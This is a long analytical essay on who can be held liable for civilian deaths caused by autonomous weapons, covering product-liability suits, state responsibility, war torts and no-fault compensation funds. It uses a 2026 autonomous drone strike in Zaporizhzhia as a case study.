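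A farmer's family might not be able to use the directive. It covers products supplied on the EU market, so it may not cover a drone that a European company sends directly to an army outside the EU. A court might also apply the law of the country where the farmer died instead. And EU treaties let member states withhold information to protect their essential security interests, which could cause the same problem as state secrets do in America.

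If the directive did apply, it would help the family prove its case. A court could order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refused. It could also presume a defect when technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, as long as the family showed that a defect was likely. This partly solves the problem Human Rights Watch identified with complex software.

A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A claimant can normally establish a presumption of defect by showing that the product broke mandatory safety rules. The EU's AI Act sets no such rules for autonomous weapons, because it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion does not block a liability claim, but a claimant cannot use the AI Act to establish the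 presumption.

The manufacturer could try the development-risk defence, which applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The company's own ignorance is not enough. The defence would be weak for the tractor error, which a test on farmland would have revealed, and stronger for an error caused by a completely new enemy trick. If the manufacturer keeps control of the drone through software updates, it has to keep up with new knowledge for as long as it has that control. Member states may withdraw the defence for particular types of product.

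The directive does not make governments liable for what their soldiers do. National law governs claims against governments and can be just as restrictive as American law. In 2009, a German colonel called in an airstrike on two fuel tankers near Kunduz, Afghanistan, and the strike killed many civilians. Germany's highest civil court ruled in 2016 that the country's law on compensation for officials' misconduct did not cover military operations abroad.

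### Should weapon makers be immune?

There are three main arguments for protecting manufacturers from lawsuits. The most persuasive is that deciding how readily a drone should fire means weighing soldiers' lives against civilians' lives, and elected governments are better placed to do that than a jury that has met only the victim's family. The second is that liability could disrupt supply. The majority in *Boyle* feared that companies would refuse to make what the military wanted, and the judge in *Bentzlin* feared that they would make it too slowly. The third is that companies would raise their prices to cover the risk, so taxpayers would end up paying for claims from which the government itself is immune.

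Brennan replied that liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm. Suppose fitting a $200 camera to each of 1,000 drones would prevent two wrongful deaths, and a court would award $1 million for each death. A liable company would fit the cameras, because leaving them out would cost it $2,000 per drone in damages. An immune company would leave them out to save $200 per drone, unless the army asked for them. The army might pay slightly more for the liable company's drones, but they would be safer.

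The incentive is weaker if the army has only one possible supplier, because that supplier could leave out the camera and add the full $2,000 to its price. Brennan accepted that lawsuits would hardly affect companies that could pass on all their costs. But lawsuits would not deter such companies from making weapons either, so the argument about supply would also be weaker.

The judge in *Bentzlin* thought that the government could discipline bad manufacturers by cancelling contracts or prosecuting them. It has good reason to do so when a missile kills its own Marines, but less when a drone kills a foreign farmer, especially if the drone also destroys many tanks.

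The line drawn in *Hencely* seems about right. If officials knew about the tractor problem and accepted it to destroy more tanks, the company should not be liable for their decision. If the company made a mistake that no official chose, there is no military judgment to protect. But an official may approve a 95% success rate without asking what happens in the other 5%, and it is debatable whether the official has then chosen those errors.

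### How the 2015 analysis has aged

Human Rights Watch called immunity "an almost insurmountable hurdle" and wrote that manufacturers could not be sued over acts committed in wartime. That was a fair summary of the appeals-court rulings in 2015, but it is too sweeping after *Hencely*. Its practical warnings still hold, because lawsuits remain slow and expensive and families still need experts to explain the technology.

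Human Rights Watch's conclusion that the lack of accountability was a reason to ban these weapons is less convincing, because the same gap exists for weapons that people fire. The families of Flight 655 lost their lawsuits even though a human captain had given the order, and so did the families of the Marines. Autonomy does make the gap more important in one way, because more of the fault may lie with the company that wrote the software when there is no careless gunner to blame.

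### One claim from beginning to end

In this hypothetical case, an American drone kills a farmer in an allied country. The Pentagon's contract allowed the drone to mistake at most one tractor in 1,000 for a tank, but it actually mistakes 50. The manufacturer knew this from its tests and did not tell the Pentagon. These facts are about as favorable to the family as they could be, but the claim could still fail at almost every stage.

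1. The family has to find out what killed the farmer. A neighbour finds a piece of the drone with a serial number. If it had burned completely, the claim might end here.
2. The family asks the American military for compensation. It refuses, because the death resulted from combat. A lawsuit against the government would fail for the same reason, so only the company is left.
3. A lawyer files a lawsuit in the company's home state. The claim fails if the family has missed the deadline, which is often two or three years. The court might also apply the law of the farmer's country, which could be less favourable.
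4. The company argues that judges cannot examine military operations. The judge in *Nejad* would have agreed. The family's lawyer replies that the case is about the company's tests, not the army's tactics.
5. The company argues that it owed no duty of care to anyone in a combat zone. If the judge follows *Koohi*, the family loses. If the judge thinks *Hencely* has overtaken it, the case continues.
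6. The company tries the contractor defence. It fails, because the drone did not meet the contract and the company hid a known danger. If officials had knowingly accepted the higher error rate, the company would have a much stronger defence.
7. The government claims that the contract, the tests and the drone's records are state secrets. The judge may dismiss the case, as in *White*. It can continue only if both sides can argue it fairly without the secret evidence.
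8. The family has to prove that the defect caused the death. Even a drone that met the contract would sometimes attack a tractor. But 49 of every 50 such errors are above the permitted rate, so the defect is very probably to blame. If the real rate were 1.5 in 1,000, only a third of the errors would be excess ones, and the family would need other evidence. The company will also blame the commander for sending the drone over farmland.
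9. The jury awards damages, and the family has to collect them. The company may be bankrupt. The government may also have agreed to cover its losses, which a 1958 law allows for unusually hazardous work. The family would then get its money, but from taxpayers.

The request to the military was hopeless from the start. The claim against the company could fail at eight points. If the family had an independent 70% chance of getting past each one, it would have about a 6% chance of being paid. The company's lawyers could do the same calculation, so any settlement offer would probably be small.

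## What other ways of assigning blame or compensation are proposed?

Since lawsuits over wartime deaths usually fail, lawyers and philosophers have looked for other people to blame and other ways to compensate victims. The most developed proposal would make a state pay for unlawful killings by its autonomous weapons even if nobody was careless. Others would put more pressure on the commander, or pay victims regardless of who was at fault. Payment by the state looks the most promising for victims, but few states seem willing to bind themselves to it, and what they now pay voluntarily is probably too little to change how they test weapons.

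### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. An ordinary machine's manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by explaining how the machine will behave. For example, if a candle burns down a house during normal use, the operator is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is.

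A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory doesn't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator could have predicted this. The lift learns by trial and error, so it has to make some mistakes. Matthias argued that it is unjust to hold anyone responsible if nobody had enough control over what the machine did. Society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

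Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. He imagined an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument has five steps:

1. An army may use a type of weapon only if someone can justly take responsibility for the deaths it typically causes. Anything less treats the enemy "like vermin".
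2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the army of the risk, or if the machine has learned to make choices they could not predict.
3. The commander is not responsible if the machine really chose the target, because the commander did not control that choice.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
5. Nobody is responsible, so using the weapon is wrong.

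Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who decide for themselves whom to shoot but are too young to be blamed. He thought requiring human confirmation would avoid the problem until faster combat and jammed radio links pushed armies to drop the requirement. He also noted that confirmation might not be enough, because a pilot who relies on a computer to label aircraft as friend or foe may not be fully responsible for shooting down the wrong one.

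The usual reply is that someone always chose to launch the weapon. Sparrow accepted this for the weapons of his day. He compared them to artillery, where an officer who fires a shell accepts the risk that it will land in the wrong place. But he thought blaming the officer became less fair as machines made more of the choice themselves. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already provides a way to share responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a sufficiently senior person could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance. A bereaved family would then have someone to hold responsible, and the volunteer could hardly call the blame unfair. But blaming a general who could not have prevented the death might be largely symbolic.

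The third step is the weakest in the case of a drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank. The drone has not formed its own plan. Nobody can predict which tractor it will attack, but testers can estimate how often it will make this mistake, and a commander who knows the rate accepts those errors much as a gunner accepts stray shells. Matthias dismissed this kind of answer because statistics about lifts don't guarantee that a particular lift will work, but a gunner has no guarantee about a particular shell either. The gap is more serious if the weapon keeps learning in the field, or if nobody could reasonably have known how often it would go wrong.

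### Why prosecutors would struggle

Even if a commander is morally responsible, a court may be unable to convict them. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) explains that war crimes generally require a person to act wilfully, which means intending the harm or knowingly accepting the risk of it, so carelessness is not enough. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, is usually stricter and requires people to mean to cause a result or to know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. A commander who knew only that a drone *might* hit a tractor could fall outside that rule.

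Blame is still easy to assign in some cases. Someone who deliberately programmed a drone to attack farmers would be guilty, and so would an officer who recklessly released a weapon in a city knowing that it could not distinguish soldiers from civilians. It is hard to assign blame when everyone acts in good faith and the weapon destroys a village anyway.

Prosecutors can also charge a commander over crimes by subordinates. They must show that the commander had effective control over them, knew or had reason to know of their crimes, and failed to prevent or punish those crimes. This doctrine does not suit machines, because a drone has no will, so it commits no crime for the commander to prevent, and nobody can punish it afterwards. The commander may also have had no warning. To find that a commander had reason to know, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required information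 alarming enough to justify further inquiry. It is unclear whether one drone's wrongful attack would count as a warning about every other drone of the same model. It probably should if they run the same software, because they are likely to share the fault.

Boutin (2021), in *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a paper for advisers to the Dutch government, is more hopeful about prosecuting commanders. She argues that a commander might be reckless for knowingly deploying an unpredictable weapon, and might also be responsible for failing to find out how it performs. She thinks the operator will often have too little control to be guilty. She also thinks prosecuting developers for anything short of deliberate wrongdoing would probably be scapegoating, and that civil claims against them would be more appropriate.

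*Who's to Blame (Part 6)* (Scherer, 2016) proposes making it easier to hold the commander liable. A human would have to monitor the weapon continuously and have adequate means of controlling it. If the weapon committed an illegal act, a court would presume that the commander responsible for monitoring it had been negligent, and the commander would have to rebut this presumption. After the attack on the tractor, for example, the commander might produce a log showing that they had checked the area and tried to stop the drone. The presumption would give at least one person a strong reason to keep monitoring the weapon.

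Scherer rejected an even tougher rule that would convict commanders even if they were not at fault, because many officers help decide when and where to use a weapon and it is hard to say how far up the chain of command guilt should go. His own proposal doesn't entirely avoid this problem, since the general who gave one officer 50 drones to watch might escape blame, while the officer who had 12 seconds to judge each target would have to prove their innocence.

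Crootof opposes making negligence a war crime. She argues that fatal accidents are so common in war that nearly every commander would become a criminal, and prosecutors would then seem to choose their cases for political reasons. Her objection might not apply if armies used the presumption in disciplinary hearings instead of criminal trials. The penalty might then be a lost command rather than a prison sentence, but the family would still get no money.

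### What states already owe

A state that breaks international law already has a duty to make full reparation: restoring what it damaged if it can, compensating for what it cannot restore, and, where neither is enough, acknowledging the wrong or apologising. This duty does not require proof that a particular soldier had a guilty mind. If a country's own forces launch a drone, the commander's decision to launch it normally counts as an act of the state, even if the commander exceeded orders.

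Boutin notes that a state can break its obligations before it uses a weapon, for example by developing one that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict. There may then be a violation but no victim to compensate.

Holding a state responsible is harder when it supplies the weapon to a militia. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, required proof that the state had directed or enforced the militia's violations. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) argues that such proof is extremely difficult to obtain when AI systems are opaque and human control is weak. It favors the Yugoslavia tribunal's test, which requires only that the state had overall control of the group.

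For the farmer's family, the bigger problem is getting anyone to enforce the duty. They would usually depend on their own government to make a claim against the other state, and a government that relies on American troops for its defence may prefer not to make one.

### War torts

Crootof wants to make the existing duty clearer and easier to use. She borrows from tort law, which lets injured people sue, and proposes the term "war tort" for a serious violation of the law of armed conflict that a state is responsible for. The same attack could be both a war tort and a war crime, just as a punch can lead to both a lawsuit and a prosecution.

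Crootof's model is the accident law that grew out of the Industrial Revolution. New machines unintentionally injured many strangers, but society wanted to keep using the machines, so banning them or prosecuting their owners made little sense. Accident law let the machines run but could make those responsible pay for the injuries. Crootof thinks autonomous weapons have created a similar need, because they are useful and will sometimes cause unintended disasters.

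A war tort could occur if an autonomous weapon patrolling the sea torpedoed a cruise ship, or if a ground robot meant to protect troops entered a village and killed everyone there. Civilian deaths from a lawful attack would not be war torts. Crootof admits that "serious" is vague and expects states to settle its meaning through practice, as they have with war crimes.

She argues that the state should pay because it buys the weapons, decides how to use them and has enough money to compensate the victims. It should also face strict liability, so that a victim's family would not have to prove carelessness in millions of lines of code. Domestic law often applies strict liability to activities that stay dangerous however careful people are, such as keeping a dangerous animal. Without it, victims would get no compensation for an accident that was nobody's fault. The state could defend itself by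 proving that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk. A tribunal would have to apply that defence narrowly, or the state could claim that a farmer took such a risk by ploughing his field during a war.

Under strict liability, the family would not have to prove carelessness, but it would still have to prove a violation of the law. This is a serious gap in the proposal, because lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake is a violation. In 2005, a commission ruling on claims between Eritrea and Ethiopia accepted that shelling might have damaged civilian property, but asked whether Eritrea had aimed at civilians or otherwise acted unlawfully. The United States and Israel also hold that breaching the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters requires some intent. On that view, a drone strike that killed a farmer despite careful testing and planning might not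 be unlawful, and the state would then owe nothing. A treaty could fix this by defining the violation by its result, such as an attack on a civilian whom the weapon mistook for a lawful target.

Claims would also need a court that could hear them. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved consent, and in 2016 only 72 of the 193 UN members had given general consent to its jurisdiction. The United States, Russia, China and France had not. Crootof suggests a special tribunal limited to autonomous weapons, which states might find less threatening because it could not hear other complaints. Independent officials, whom she calls "International Representative Plaintiffs", would bring cases for victims who lacked the money to sue or whose governments refused to help.

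Crootof also proposes that the treaty's members open their own courts to these claims, which might mean giving up their immunity from suit. One country could pass such a law alone, but she prefers a treaty because national courts that judge foreign armies tend to cause diplomatic disputes.

### Strict liability for some weapons only

*War Torts, Autonomous Weapon Systems, and Liability*, a later student note in the Cardozo Law Review, would make states strictly liable for lethal, fully autonomous weapons. For semi-autonomous or non-lethal weapons, victims would have to prove negligence, mainly by the designers or manufacturers. The reasoning is that a person involved in an attack can avoid or reduce the danger, but nobody can redirect a fully autonomous weapon once it has chosen the wrong target.

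The note deals more with American law than Crootof does, and identifies governments' immunity from lawsuits as the main obstacle. It also points out that the Military Claims Act, which pays for some damage by American forces anywhere in the world, does not cover combat and gives people no right to sue if officials reject their claim.

Dividing weapons this way gives states an incentive to hire someone to approve each target, because that could move their drones from strict liability to negligence even if the person approved everything within seconds. The family would then have a harder case, although the farmer was no safer. Crootof's version has a similar weakness, since she suggests that negligence may be the better standard for weapons that are not autonomous. It would be safer to apply strict liability whenever software identified the wrong target, whether or not a person then approved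 it.

### Flight 655 and payments without blame

States sometimes compensate victims while denying that they have to. Eight days after the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the White House said it would offer the victims' families compensation. Iran later sued the United States in the International Court of Justice. The United States disputed the court's jurisdiction, but in 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million for the families, more than $200,000 for each person killed. It never admitted fault. Iran's claim secured this money after families had sued in American courts and lost.

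Payments in ground wars have been less generous. Crootof cites a report that the United States paid about $32 million to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and the spring of 2007. Officials can make such condolence payments quickly and without a trial. They sometimes find ways around the Foreign Claims Act's exclusion of combat-related claims when they think paying serves American interests. But two families with the same loss may get different amounts, or one may get nothing, and neither can appeal to a court.

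Michael Reisman, a law professor whom Crootof quotes, argued that states should have a firmer duty to compensate injured civilians and bereaved families "directly and promptly", whether or not the attack had broken the law. Compensation would then not depend on whether the attack was an honest mistake or on finding a careless person. Senator Charles Robb made a similar point about a peacetime accident in 1998, when an American military jet on a training flight in Italy cut the cable of a cable car, killing 20 people. Robb argued that it might never be clear whose act had caused the accident, but that the United States was clearly responsible in the end.

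A no-fault fund could put Reisman's idea into practice. One possible model is the American fund for vaccine injuries, which is financed by a small tax on vaccines. Each state might pay $500 a year into the fund for every armed autonomous drone it owned. With 10,000 drones, that would raise $5 million a year, enough to pay 25 families $200,000 each. A family would have to show only that such a drone had killed their relative and that he was a civilian. Even this could be difficult to show if the drone had burned or the army insisted that he was a fighter.

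A flat fee per drone would encourage states to own fewer drones, but not to make each one safer. The fund could charge more for models that killed more civilians, as insurers do with bad drivers, but this would give states another reason to deny that the people killed were civilians.

| Approach | Who pays or answers | What someone must prove | What it mainly does |
|---|---|---|---|
| War crimes trial | The person convicted | Intent, or recklessness under some rules | Blames people; deters deliberate and reckless attacks |
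| Scherer's presumption | The supervising commander | An illegal act, after which the commander must disprove negligence | Blames the commander and encourages supervision |
| Existing duty of reparation | The state | A violation by the state | Compensates and acknowledges the wrong, if anyone enforces it |
| War torts | The state | A serious violation, but not carelessness | Compensates; deters if payments are high enough |
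| Limited strict liability | The state for lethal autonomous weapons; mainly the makers for others | Harm in the first case, negligence in the second | Compensates some victims; could encourage token human approval |
| No-fault fund | States that own the weapons | That the weapon harmed a civilian | Compensates without blame; deters if fees depend on safety |
| Condolence payment | A state that chooses to pay | Whatever its officials ask for | Gives some families money, with little deterrence or blame |

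### When would an army pay for more testing?

The argument that strict liability deters accidents depends on money. Suppose an army expects its drones to kill 40 civilians by mistake over their working lives. Another $3 million of testing on farmland would let engineers fix most of the errors and reduce the number to ten. An army that cared only about its budget would pay for the tests if they cost less than the compensation they saved:

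deaths prevented × share of families paid × payment per death > cost of testing

If every family received $200,000, roughly what the United States paid over Flight 655, the tests would save 30 × $200,000 = $6 million, well above their $3 million cost. The tests would break even if compensation averaged $100,000 per death prevented, including deaths for which the family would receive nothing.

| What families receive | Compensation saved by testing | Is the $3 million worth spending? |
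|---|---|---|
| All receive $200,000 | $6 million | Yes |
| One in five receives $200,000 | $1.2 million | No |
| All receive $5,000 | $150,000 | No |
| All receive $200,000 from the general budget | $6 million for the government, nothing for the army | Yes for the government, no for the army |

Haidar Saleh received $5,000 after his detention at Abu Ghraib. At that level of compensation, the tests would save money only if they cost less than $150,000. Requiring families to prove carelessness would also weaken the incentive if only a few could do so.

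The last row may be the most realistic. If the national treasury pays the families, the office that buys the drones saves nothing by testing them, although testing would save taxpayers $3 million overall. The government could charge the compensation to that office's budget, but the office might then ask for a larger budget the following year.

Strict liability also gives the army a reason to use the drones less. The ten deaths remaining after the extra tests would still cost it $2 million. If half of them came from missions near villages, the army could save $1 million by cancelling those missions, and might do so if the missions had little military value. Under a negligence rule, it might owe nothing for those deaths because it had tested the drones properly.

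### Would states agree, and should they?

States have little obvious reason to agree to pay for war torts. Crootof acknowledges that they have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for environmental damage and that few have come into force. She expects weapons to be different because a catastrophe would lead to demands to punish someone. States might then rather pay than see prosecutors stretch criminal law to cover an accident. She also thinks states resist blame more than payment. Many Germans, for example, found the Treaty of Versailles humiliating because they read its clause on responsibility for the First World War as a declaration of guilt.

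Flight 655 only partly supports her argument. The outcry did not lead to criminal charges that stretched the law. The United States was willing to pay but would not admit fault, and public acceptance of fault is one aim of a war-torts system. A no-fault fund may therefore be easier to negotiate, but families who want the army to admit it did wrong would not get that admission.

Another objection is that enemies will not pay. A law-abiding state could spend millions on compensation while its opponent ignored the tribunal, and an armed group might have no money to pay. This is unfair to the state that pays, but it is a weak reason to refuse the farmer's family, who had no say in what the enemy did. A treaty could let a tribunal collect from an enemy's frozen assets, and allied states could take on the duty together so that none was at a disadvantage relative to the others.

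The worry that liability could push armies towards worse weapons is harder to answer. Suppose an army had to pay $200,000 for each person its drones wrongly killed, but nothing for those killed by its artillery. It would then have a financial reason to use artillery, even if artillery would wrongly kill 30 people and drones would kill ten. The obvious solution is to extend liability to every weapon. Crootof raises that possibility but leaves it for later work, and states would be even less likely to agree to it.

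Finally, a rich army might treat compensation as a price for killing and decide that it could afford to pay. Crootof quotes law professor John Coffee's remark that "tort law prices, while criminal law prohibits". The whole Flight 655 settlement equals about 0.005% of the spending in the latest American defence bill. She replies that war torts would operate alongside criminal law, so a commander who deliberately killed civilians could still go to prison. Most wrongful deaths now cost an army little or nothing, so even a modest price would be an improvement. But an army could still decide that paying for the tractor error every year was cheaper than fixing it. A tribunal could discourage this by doubling the payment each time the army repeated an error it already knew about.

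## What wartime harm would confirmation and recall both miss?

On the morning of 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. It hit a wall nearby and exploded, killing three civilians. Nobody seems to have been steering it, but people had reportedly sent it to attack a petrol station, so mistaken identification by the software was not the main problem. Human confirmation and recall are meant to catch mistakes, but much of the harm that civilians suffer in war comes from attacks that somebody wanted, that the law allows, or that nobody examines.

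### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The fullest account is a New York Times investigation, Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), which draws on drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and the forensic team that studied the wreckage. Operators had programmed the drone, a Molniya, to fly to a petrol station and then pick out its exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks. It never reached them and, according to the Russian investigative outlet The Insider, failed to get round a building near the station. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who had tried to run away, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

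The evidence that the drone was autonomous is circumstantial but fairly strong. Drones that investigators recovered in the city had cameras but no antennas, so a pilot could not have steered them by radio. They contained Jetson Orins, minicomputers that the American chip company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the data on the minicomputer was not encrypted. They found pictures of the terrain, which the drone could use to navigate, and code that showed which objects it had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by another Russian outlet, adds that the drone was flying in a group of about six and that none was transmitting radio signals.

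Nearly all of this comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in publicising it. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own, but the photographs showed two drones other than the one that killed the three people. Meduza points out that the wreckage of that drone does not appear in the Times article.

How much the machine decided is also debatable. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert whom Kramer interviewed, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects." People had chosen the city, the station and the type of object, and left the drone to choose the tank.

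Humans clearly chose to target petrol stations. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been testing these drones on pumps and propane tanks, as well as on military recruitment centres, though it is not clear why. Russian forces hit petrol stations in the Kharkiv region the same morning, according to the Ukrainian news site DSnews.ua (2026). Three days later, a drone hit another station in Zaporizhzhia, killing one person and injuring three, the news agency UNN (2026) reported. On 26 July, Russian forces dropped guided bombs on a petrol station and homes in the city. *1 Dead, 6 Injured in Russian Bomb Strike on Zaporizhzhia* (Dubovyk, 2026) does not describe those bombs as autonomous.

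### What each remedy would have done

If Russia had required a person to confirm the strike on 6 July, the drone would have needed a video link, and someone would have had to check that the building on the screen was the right petrol station. It was, so they would probably have approved the strike. They might instead have noticed Bubynets running and called off the attack, or steered round the building and hit the propane tanks, which could have killed more people.

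A recall would have put the people at the petrol station in more danger. Russian engineers would have treated the drone's inability to get past a building as the defect, and repairing it would have made the drone better at hitting petrol stations. A recall serves the weapon's owner, so it protects civilians only if the owner regards hitting them as a fault.

A product-liability claim would also have been hard to bring. The victims' families could hardly expect a Russian court to make the drone's manufacturer pay. Nvidia can be sued in American courts, but its minicomputer apparently worked properly. The company describes the minicomputer as a consumer product for students, developers and startups. It says it does not sell the device in Russia and cannot track every unit that third parties resell.

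Ukrainian civilians are making a different argument in *Kovalenko v. Ubiquiti*, their lawsuit against a New York networking company in federal court in Manhattan. They allege that the company's equipment supported the Russian army's communications, according to *Corporate Human Rights Liability in U.S. Courts Over Russia's Drone War*, an analysis by the law firm Littler. TechRadar's *Ubiquiti sued by Ukrainian families* reports that the plaintiffs include bereaved families and that the equipment is a long-range wireless bridge. They do not need to show that the bridge was defective, since their complaint is about whom it helped. If they win, families in Zaporizhzhia might try something similar against a chip supplier, though they would have to address the chip's passage through resellers.

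Prosecutors might have a better case than the families' lawyers. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, asks who intended the three deaths, given that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim." That makes a murder charge difficult, but deliberately attacking a civilian object is a war crime regardless of who dies. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for senior Russian officers over strikes on Ukraine's power grid. Prosecutors would have to show that whoever chose the petrol station knew it was civilian. Russia could reply that the station fuelled army vehicles, and the question would then be whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive.

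### When the order is the problem

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is meant to minimise attacks that the operators did not intend. This makes sense for an army that means to obey the law, but it does not address unlawful attacks that are intended. If a commander told a drone to destroy ambulances and it destroyed 12, it would pass every safety test that compared its behaviour with its instructions.

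Confirmation is only slightly better than recall at stopping a criminal order, because the commander who gave the order would usually also choose the person who confirms it. That person might still refuse, and soldiers have a duty to refuse orders that are obviously criminal. But this safeguard depends on a junior operator defying a superior, so it is unlikely to work often.

Other deaths involve no crime. Suppose an army expects to kill two civilians each time it destroys an ammunition depot, and the law allows this because each depot is important enough. After 50 attacks, about 100 civilians are dead. A human approved every attack, every weapon hit its target, and the families have no grounds to sue. Even a war-torts system would exclude them, because it would cover only violations of the law.

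The proportionality rule weighs civilian harm against military advantage one attack at a time, so it does not limit total harm. Suppose an army destroys 50 depots and each attack is expected to kill two civilians, for a total of about 100 deaths. If better software halved the expected deaths per attack but also helped the army find and destroy 200 depots, about 200 civilians would die. The army could truthfully say that its attacks had become twice as safe. It could also argue, perhaps correctly, that destroying four times as many depots had shortened the war.

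One part of this problem does resemble a product defect. Armies use software to estimate how many civilians an attack will kill. If it predicted two deaths in each of the 50 attacks and the real average was five, 150 more civilians would die than predicted. Each attack might still be lawful, because the law judges commanders on what they could reasonably foresee. Anyone who compared the predictions with the results could find the error and correct it, but a recall system that covered only weapons would not include that comparison.

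### Every propane tank in town

A weapon can also identify every object correctly and still attack the wrong ones because its target category is too broad. If a town had 40 propane tanks and two of them supplied an army workshop, a drone ordered to attack propane tanks would find all 40, including 38 that belonged to homes, restaurants and petrol stations. The drone's test results could be flawless, because the testers would have checked whether it could tell a propane tank from a water tank. An operator who had to confirm that each object was a propane tank would correctly say yes 40 times.

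A camera usually cannot show whose tank it is, which is the important question. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that a model learns what a category looks like from training that does not include the actual object it will attack. He fears that this could let operators avoid blame, because they never saw the target themselves. That would be a poor excuse, because somebody chose the category, and a lawyer or judge can examine the decision to choose "propane tanks" for a drone over a town.

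The strike in Zaporizhzhia also shows a limit of the proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The drone was looking for propane tanks, so the ban would not have applied to it. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) supports such a ban but stresses that it would not be enough to address the wide range of concerns about these weapons. For someone filling up a car, limits on where armies may use the weapons still allowed would matter at least as much as the ban.

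### Software that is not a weapon

Suppose a program uses phone records to classify a van as belonging to a militia. If a drone carrying the program finds the van and fires, the drone is an autonomous weapon. If the program instead puts the van on a list, an officer approves the target after ten seconds, and a pilot bombs it, no autonomous weapon was involved, even though the people in the van die because of the same classification.

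Armies reportedly used Lavender in Gaza and Maven in Iran to propose targets for people to approve, so neither a rule that only requires human confirmation nor a ban on autonomous weapons would change how armies use these programs. After a wrongful strike on a van, investigators might record an intelligence failure or an officer's mistake. If they stopped there, nobody would check whether the program had made the same mistake about other vans.

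Armies could close some of this gap without a new treaty. The 1977 treaty that requires legal reviews of new weapons also applies to any new "means or method of warfare", and a government could treat targeting software as one. It would then have to decide which software to review, since maps, translation programs and weather forecasts also contribute to attacks. A reasonable rule might be to review software that identifies a particular person, vehicle or building as a target. That rule would miss a program that only ranks intelligence reports for an analyst, although such a program could also get people killed.

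Confirmation also misses errors that happen after a person approves a target. Kramer reports that Russia and Ukraine were already using AI for the "last mile" of drone attacks, in which a pilot selects a target and software then guides the drone to it. If the pilot selects a truck but the drone locks onto the bus behind it and kills the passengers, the army has still followed a confirmation rule. A recall could help with this fault, but only if someone discovered it.

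### Deaths that nobody examines

On the day of the Zaporizhzhia strike, the emergency service counted two dead and nine injured, according to the Ukrainian news site Glavnoe.in.ua (2026). The death toll later rose to three. Kramer's report that an autonomous system had caused the deaths did not appear until 24 August, seven weeks after the attack, even though the strike was in a large city, a forensic team was at work and a foreign newspaper was taking an interest.

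Other such strikes may have gone undocumented. On 3 July, DSnews.ua reported a warning from a Ukrainian specialist known as "Flash" that Russia had begun using an autonomous version of the Molniya on a mass scale in Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine says testing started in May. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the 6 July strike the first documented case of such a Russian drone killing civilians.

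Armies miss many civilian deaths from ordinary weapons too. Amnesty International and Airwars concluded that the American-led coalition killed more than 1,600 civilians in the 2017 battle for the Syrian city of Raqqa. When they published that figure in 2019, the coalition had admitted to killing 159.

Small errors are the easiest to miss. A missile that kills 100 schoolchildren leads to several inquiries, but 100 drones that each kill one farmer on a different day may lead to none, even if the same fault caused every death.

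An army can notice such a pattern by investigating a random sample of its strikes. Suppose it made 1,000 drone strikes in a year, chose 50 at random and sent people to find out who had died. If four of the 50 had hit the wrong target, the best estimate for the year would be 80 wrongful strikes, with a plausible range of about 20 to 190. This estimate is imprecise but far more informative than a count of complaints. The families in the other 950 cases would still not learn what had happened to their relatives.

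### An enemy that accepts no rules

In September 2026, Anthropic said it had stopped a group in Russia from using Claude to write software for a swarm of kamikaze drones that would need no human pilots. According to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026), the developers were writing and testing software with Anthropic's coding tool and saving the results in their own project files. A company that runs its model on its own servers can cut off a user, which is a little like a recall, but it cannot take back code the user has already saved.

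A chip maker has even less power. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) treats the resold Nvidia module as a sign of how hard it is to keep technology from an adversary. Ukrainian military intelligence also found a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile, The Insider reports. The markings showed it was made in March 2025, well after Western governments imposed sweeping export restrictions on Russia.

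No confirmation rule or recall scheme will protect people from an army or armed group that rejects both, so the people of Zaporizhzhia have more to gain from air defences and tighter export controls than from any improvement in the Pentagon's procedures. The rules are still useful for a country that accepts them, because they protect the people its own weapons might kill.

### Does cheap force lead to more war?

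Confirmation and recall both apply after a government has decided to fight. Some critics worry more about that decision. They argue that leaders who can send machines instead of soldiers will start wars more readily and fight longer, because fewer of their own people will die.

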